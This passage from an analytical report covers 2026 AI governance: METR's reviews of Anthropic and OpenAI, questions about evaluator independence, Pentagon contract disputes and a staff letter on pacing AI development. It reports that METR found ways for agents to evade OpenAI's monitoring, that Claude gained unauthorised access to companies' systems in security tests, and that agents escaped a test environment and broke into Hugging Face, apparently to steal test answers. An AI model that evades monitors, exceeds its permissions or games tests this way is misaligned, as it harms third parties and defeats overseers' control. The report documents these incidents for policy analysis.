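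METR published three assessments within about two weeks that autumn. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

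Two days later METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. METR probably deserves some credit, but the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its monitoring.

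The November study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

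Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic did not accept its reasoning.

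Readers cannot fully check that reasoning, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The company said they could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable fear, since a detailed explanation of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But the public has to rely partly on METR's word on one of the most important questions in AI policy.

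METR's requests for data can be useful even before it has analysed anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. While staff were collecting transcripts for METR in August, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

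### Are evaluators too close to the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant should not audit people they have lived with or dated.

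People also move between these organisations. According to AIWI, Daniel Ziegler, who helped organise the Right to Warn letter, has worked for OpenAI and METR and now tests Anthropic's alignment work from inside the company. William Saunders, who criticised OpenAI over SB 1047, also works at Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who may later want a job at a company has a reason not to offend it.

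METR has a stronger defence on money. It refuses payment from AI companies, whereas an ordinary accountant takes fees from the company being audited. METR also refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, though the rule on its website does not mention former employees who still own shares. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. Its funders include large foundations such as Packard and Pew. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) points out that they also include organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. Those donors may prefer alarming results, while METR's friends at the companies may prefer reassuring ones.

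Donations may not be enough if every frontier company needs a permanent team of evaluators. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, also refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free use of their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding. Pooling would prevent any single company from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee.

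METR can answer the complaint about social ties by pointing out that it called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate three weeks before the company was due to list on the stock market. An evaluator trying to please its friends would be unlikely to do that. It would also be difficult to find people who understand frontier models and know nobody who builds them.

Gyges's other charge is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. There is evidence that such dependence affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, in drafting, editing and redacting their Hugging Face report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said they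 had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they had to consider OpenAI's reaction even though they took no money from the company and had reason to be critical.

Evaluators with fewer ties to the companies would face the same pressure as long as companies could choose them and deny them access. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Evaluators were little known until a few weeks before President Trump and AI executives signed a White House accord in late September 2026 that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord gave evaluators no power over the companies. It does not say how the reviews should work, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

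### Anthropic as a safety-minded competitor

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research before he and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders argue that a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models directly, and can put pressure on competitors to be as cautious by showing that caution is compatible with commercial success. Critics reply that another well-funded company makes everyone develop AI faster.

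The best evidence that Anthropic has raised standards is that competitors copied its safety policy and OpenAI at least partly copied its use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic has also made sacrifices. In a public exchange described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed its support for SB 53, its strict filters against help with biological weapons, its delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Outside raters have generally scored it above its rivals, but not very high. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported top marks of C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI, another nonprofit.

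Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose own list included Anthropic's chip design team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called these items ordinary. They may well be ordinary for a frontier company, but the critics object that one more such company intensifies the race.

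Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Higher revenue lets these companies buy more chips. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, so not all of Anthropic's growth is extra money for the AI race. But combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, which suggests that much of it is.

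A strong new competitor also shortens the leader's lead, which reduces how long the leader could delay frontier development. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the company might have been far enough ahead to spend six months on safety without losing its position. But it might not have done so, and the board's failed attempt to replace Altman suggests that the founders would have struggled to impose a delay from inside.

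Anthropic originally answered the charge of racing by saying it would stop if it could not make its models safe, but it has since weakened that promise. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger, and the warning signs to test for, before its models reached the level below. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without defining the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for the next level.

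Anthropic started the practice of publishing a safety policy, and competitors copied it. In 2026 the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the part most likely to delay a model, a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the new version gives the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chances to veto large advances in capability. But he called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

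## Staff protests against military contracts

In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop unilaterally, but it also refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted it in response. Staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse as well, but both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon, even though Google's staff had won a similar dispute eight years earlier.

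### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (Fortune, 2018) describes the contract as part of a major push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. Most staff learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a clear policy against such work.

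*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a demand that Google turn away a military customer, and that a dozen resigned. The signatories made up nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. An email to the petitioners, quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), said that Google would also not pursue similar Pentagon contracts, but sources told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not ruled out other military work involving AI. A few days later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop surveillance that violated international norms or technology designed to cause harm. The petitioners got the cancellation they wanted, but the policy was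 narrower than they had asked for.

Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, took over the Pentagon's work, and its Maven Smart System is now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. NATO's Allied Command Operations uses it too, and Poland agreed in November 2026 to buy it for about $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The protest may have delayed the programme, but its lasting effect was on Google.

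Even that effect lasted less than seven years. In early 2025 Google removed its promises not to pursue AI for weapons or mass surveillance, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post announcing the change. Google could make the change without asking staff because what they had won in 2018 was a company policy.

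### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. In 2024 its models became the first from a frontier company to be deployed in classified government work. The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

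The label was a much heavier penalty than cancelling a contract. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth an estimated $200 million, which was little compared with its total revenue. But the label let the government forbid defence contractors to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which put Anthropic's sales to many other companies at risk. Governments normally reserve such labels for suppliers from hostile countries.

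Hegseth acted under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which disagreed.

| Law | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal district court in California | 27 August: unlawful | The court has permanently blocked this designation |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work |

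Judge Rita Lin in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them, and that they had no real reason to think it would sabotage its model.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse something the military needed. They also concluded that Hegseth had reacted to the failed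 negotiations and not to anything Anthropic said in public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was about, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond AI. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, raises the question of whether a logistics contractor would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send its employees into a war zone without protection. AI companies are affected more immediately, because any safeguard that makes a model refuse a lawful order now looks like grounds for blacklisting the company.

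On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

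The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. People familiar with the work said the department had used Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was hard to remove partly because it was embedded in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the successor to the project that Google's staff had refused to work on.

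### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic in February, it was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

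By 27 February, more than 200 people had signed a joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees calling for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March.

The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this worked only while no company knew where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were describing something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and they tried to solve it by making their positions known. But the letter could show only where the staff stood, and the staff could not commit their employers to anything.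 OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day WrittenlyHub made its count. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

Employees of the two companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed it. When Judge Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures later that month, she noted that many outside parties had described harm to the public interest, including to open discussion of AI safety. The staff may therefore have done more for a competitor in court than they did inside their own companies.

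### Google's agreement and the people who left

More than 100 AI employees at Google wrote to Dean asking for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to The Decoder. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, helped organise the letter and discussed the matter with Dean over lunch. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis. Turner said senior policy staff received the proposal and did nothing with it before Google signed. A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to his ideas.

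In April about 600 employees petitioned Google to stay out of all classified work, but it signed a classified agreement that month. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it also denies Google any right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The clause on weapons applies only where there is no "appropriate" human oversight, which leaves room to dispute what counts as appropriate. If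 the Pentagon and Google disagreed about a use, the Pentagon's view would prevail so long as the use was lawful. Google would also struggle to detect uses it objected to, because classified networks are cut off from the public internet and the company sees little of what happens on them.

So Google could tell its staff that it had written both of Anthropic's limits into the contract, but Anthropic wanted limits it could hold the Pentagon to.

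Turner resigned in June and published his reasons in July. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and that Google's restrictions were weaker than OpenAI's. He had no other job arranged and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Andreas Kirsch left in early October. He argued that current models were not robust enough for military use and that Google's oversight was not meaningful, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

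Sofia Liguori followed later that month, and spoke publicly although her contract forbade her to criticise Google. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the April agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government.

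Some DeepMind staff had been looking for a more durable way to apply pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's defence sales. Liguori also discussed unions as a way to express dissent in her interviews with Biddle. A union can speak for people who are afraid to complain under their own names. However, a British employer legally forced to recognise a union has to bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognise one and still refuse to discuss its customers.

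### Why the result of 2018 was not repeated

Far fewer people joined in than in 2018. The 600 who signed the April petition were about 0.3% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, roughly a fifteenth of the proportion that had signed in 2018. Another open letter to management had about a thousand signatures by early May. Few employees are known to have resigned over military work, but few had in 2018 either, when Google's managers faced a much larger group of protesting staff who might still leave.

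One possible reason is the labour market. Technology companies have laid off many thousands of people since 2022, so an ordinary Google engineer has more reason to keep quiet than in 2018. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. The labour market explains much less about AI researchers, since companies are competing fiercely to hire them. But leaving Google achieved little for them, because OpenAI and xAI had signed military deals too, and Anthropic had worked for the military until the Pentagon forced it out.

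Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though another company could take over the contract. By 2026, the value of the business and the identity of the competitors had changed. By June of that year, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Any of the three that refused would have handed an important customer to its closest rivals. But the Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove Claude even with willing suppliers, so a joint refusal by all the frontier companies, as called for in the open letter, would have given them real bargaining power for a while.

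The government's threats made joint refusal much less likely. In 2018 Google mainly risked losing government sales, but in 2026 it could see that a company that refused might also lose customers among defence contractors. When Google signed in April, Lin had blocked most of the government's measures, but the D.C. Circuit had declined to lift the FASCSA designation, so the risk remained. No direct evidence shows that this risk decided the matter for Google's executives, though it would be surprising if they had ignored it.

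Google had stopped giving way to its staff long before Hegseth threatened anyone, so state pressure cannot be the whole explanation. After Maven it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made protests harder to organise, according to a person interviewed by Fortune (2026) in May. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees who had protested against Project Nimbus. That year about 200 people at DeepMind, 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to deny military users access to their technology. About the same proportion of staff had signed the Maven petition. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes one employee as saying that they had received "no meaningful response". Google dropped its weapons pledge a few months later.

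The change in management therefore looks like the main cause at Google. Its leaders had decided they wanted military business and had made it harder for staff to object. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably matters more for the future, because it would also deter a company whose leaders agreed with their staff.

### The case for supplying the military

Defenders of these contracts argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country uses its weapons within the law. On this view, a company that trains its model to refuse lawful tasks gives itself, without voters' approval, a veto over military operations. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the government's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. It is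 harder for a commander to plan around a model that might refuse in an untested situation than around a tool with known limits.

They also argue that democracies need the best technology because their adversaries will use whatever they have. The Pentagon official Emil Michael has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Poland's defence minister defended buying Maven by saying that no European company could offer the same capabilities and that NATO already used the system in exercises. That is a practical consideration for a country near Russia, and a researcher in London or California who refuses to help bears some responsibility for the result. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accepts that Google can work with Western democracies against China, but denies that this means giving in to every demand the Trump administration makes.

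Anthropic's opponents have used its own warnings about AI against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank pointed the D.C. Circuit to the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Insiders who campaign on the dangers of AI will probably see their warnings used the same way, because the more dangerous a technology is, the stronger the case for state control, and the state may not want to use that control for caution.

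The argument about elected governments is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to punish the one that declined. In October, seventeen former senior national security officials who had served under both parties also criticized the ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards and cut the government off from useful models. Not everyone with military experience thinks that speed should come first. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, has questioned whether the Pentagon is sacrificing rigorous testing. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that people cannot meaningfully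 check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time.

Almost all of these protests concerned military use of AI rather than how fast it should advance. The Maven petitioners wanted Google to leave one programme and adopt a policy against similar work, and the 2026 signatories wanted two limits on what the military could do with finished models. The companies could have met all these demands and still trained their next models on the same schedule. Liguori objected more broadly, writing to colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in the present society was "a terrible idea" and that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm.

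## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

Liguori had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) while she still worked at Google. The letter was published on 28 July with the signatures of more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that the world may therefore need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

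The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development later, if it became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down, or the government to order a slowdown.

### What the wording made possible

Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that three choices made the letter easy to sign. It separated preparing to act from acting now. It used the word "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown". It also did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be, so people could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

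The letter's signatories disagree about whether AI should slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must slow it to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would prefer a planned response to a panicked one. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

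The insiders who signed the letter wanted preparation, but their number does not show how many would support a slowdown if a government proposed one.

The letter also leaves others to decide what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, how long it would last and whether companies would have to obey. Its term "tools" could mean a treaty, a device that monitors chips or a test of how much research AI is doing. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure where the frontier is.

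Fist, Khan and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They would first define the level of automated research at which severe risks become likely. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work such as making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The AI Futures Project similarly proposes reserving most computing power for customers and safety research, but would make this compulsory.

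Fist and Khan were not convinced that pacing would do more good than harm. They found good evidence that AI is moving towards fully automated research, but weaker evidence about how much this would speed up progress or endanger people. They still favoured preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Their recommendations include giving the government more information about automated research and developing technology that lets rivals who distrust each other check that both are keeping an agreement.

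### Who organised it and who signed

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped organise the letter. Encode had earlier campaigned for SB 53. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the language. That makes the letter quite different from the staff protests over military contracts, in which employees were trying to change their managers' minds. OpenAI's later endorsement is weak evidence that its staff had persuaded it of anything, since the company had helped choose the words.

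A copy of the list saved on launch day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by the start of August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Most signatories had therefore signed before the letter was public.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July.

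| Company | Signatures in the launch-day copy | Signatures Trask counted | Staff on LinkedIn | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn relies on people to describe their own jobs. Some employees have no profile, and some former employees never update theirs. Press estimates of staff wealth at Anthropic's listing imply that the company had about 5,300 employees in November, fewer than LinkedIn showed in July, so its true share may have been slightly above 9.8%.

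Google's figure has a bigger problem because the staff count seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatures come from all of Google, including at least one person in its cloud business. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed was therefore probably below 1.9%. The 199 signatures equal about 0.1% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees.

Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. The signatories included:

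- from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann;
- from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen;
- from Google, Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon;
- from Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research.

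DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever signed soon after the launch, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Sutskever added that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

Signing had become much safer since 2024, when all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter stayed anonymous. Two years later, the company's chief scientist signed a public warning under his own name. Almost a quarter of the people who signed Pacing the Frontier on launch day still chose to remain anonymous, even though the letter had done little harm to their employers and two of the largest had endorsed it.

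Amodei was the only chief executive of a large frontier company among the prominent names at launch. Altman and Demis Hassabis were missing, although both had spoken in favour of similar ideas. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. All but 18 of the signatures in the launch-day copy came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so at most 18 came from Chinese laboratories. The lack of Chinese signatures is a serious gap in support for an international effort, though it would have been odd for Chinese researchers to petition the US government.

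### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, a week before the letter came out, and journalists covered the two together. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day the letter was released, he said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. The incident helped the letter get attention and probably made Altman more willing to support it in public.

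The Hugging Face break-in explains less about why people signed. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and its central worry, recursive self-improvement, predates the break-in. Favaro and Clark had written in June that the world needed a way to coordinate a pause in AI development. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people probably signed out of a general unease with many causes.

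The wider public took longer to react. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast that in mid-August the break-in was on people's radar but "wasn't huge yet", and that people were angrier about data centres. Later reports made the break-in look much worse. OpenAI's first account had described two models, but by the autumn *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that about 1,200 agents had escaped, that hundreds had attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The incident therefore gave more support to September's calls for a slowdown than to the July letter.

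The break-in also supports the letter less directly than the coverage implied. It showed that a company could lose control of AI it had already built, and better security might fix that without slowing development. But the signatories were worried about a future in which AI does most of the research, and a company that needs days to notice what its agents have done is badly prepared for that.

### Endorsements and objections

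Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In the full statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said the letter agreed with its research on recursive self-improvement. Hadas Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

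Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked his competitors on the day his chief scientist signed the letter. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, he called their discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had backed a different letter supporting open weights, which let anyone download and run a model. Open weights would make pacing harder, because a company that has released a model's weights cannot later limit the model's use in research.

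The Next Web lists three objections that critics raised immediately. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories answer that the effort has to be international, and that countries need tools for checking each other before any of them slows down. Preparing those tools gives China no advantage, so Catalini's objection does not apply to the letter's request. It would be a strong objection if the American government built the tools, failed to get China's agreement and then used them only at home.

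Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories that "it is their company. They could just stop." Commenting on the letter, Gao gave the usual answer that nobody is willing to stop alone. Competition limits what a single company can achieve, but Sinofsky has a point about the executives, who did not need the government's permission to start designing a system of mutual checks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said when he signed that he wanted laboratories to begin voluntarily.

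Antitrust law gave the executives a reason to involve the government before agreeing to slow down together. Holland & Knight points out that an existing law protecting joint research covers only part of the risk, so companies may need Congress to create an exemption.

The third objection is that large companies want rules that keep smaller competitors out. The letter doesn't settle this, because the effect depends on the rules. A limit on the most capable models would slow the leaders and let others catch up, while a freeze on every company's progress, or a licence that only a rich company could afford, would protect the leaders. Zuckerberg's opposition is consistent with the objection even though Meta is a large company, because Meta trails the leaders and would lose from a freeze. Fist and Khan recognised the danger and advised against any new regulator that could concentrate power in a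 few companies.

Other critics thought the signatories had asked for too little. Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, considered the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still far from candid, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Mowshowitz would also have said more about the danger of extinction, but thought a blunter letter would have lost signatures. Signatories with stronger views could publish them as personal comments, and about 70 people had commented by the end of the first day.

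Former OpenAI staff had got the company to stop threatening their equity by demanding one specific change that it could easily make. The pacing letter was also easy to support, but its cautious wording named no agency, budget or deadline, so an official could agree with all of it and do nothing. The signatories also had no leverage over the government comparable to what OpenAI's staff had over its board in 2023.

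Schulman thought the letter was valuable mainly because it created common knowledge, meaning that everyone could now see that everyone else was worried. That could matter if companies hold back only when they expect their rivals to do the same, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the letter gave companies uneven evidence about their rivals. Nearly half the launch-day signatures came from Anthropic, which had already called for a joint pause, and Google's management had said nothing.

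### Whether anyone has begun the work

By early December 2026, no US agency or international body appeared to have taken up the signatories' request to develop tools for pacing. But the US government had delayed individual models before the letter came out. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and it made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reported that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. Blocking a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which is what the signatories wanted to pace.

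The obvious agency for the job is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in July it had strong technical staff but no power to make anyone act on its advice, and it played only a minor role in the decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its British counterpart had almost six times its funding. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

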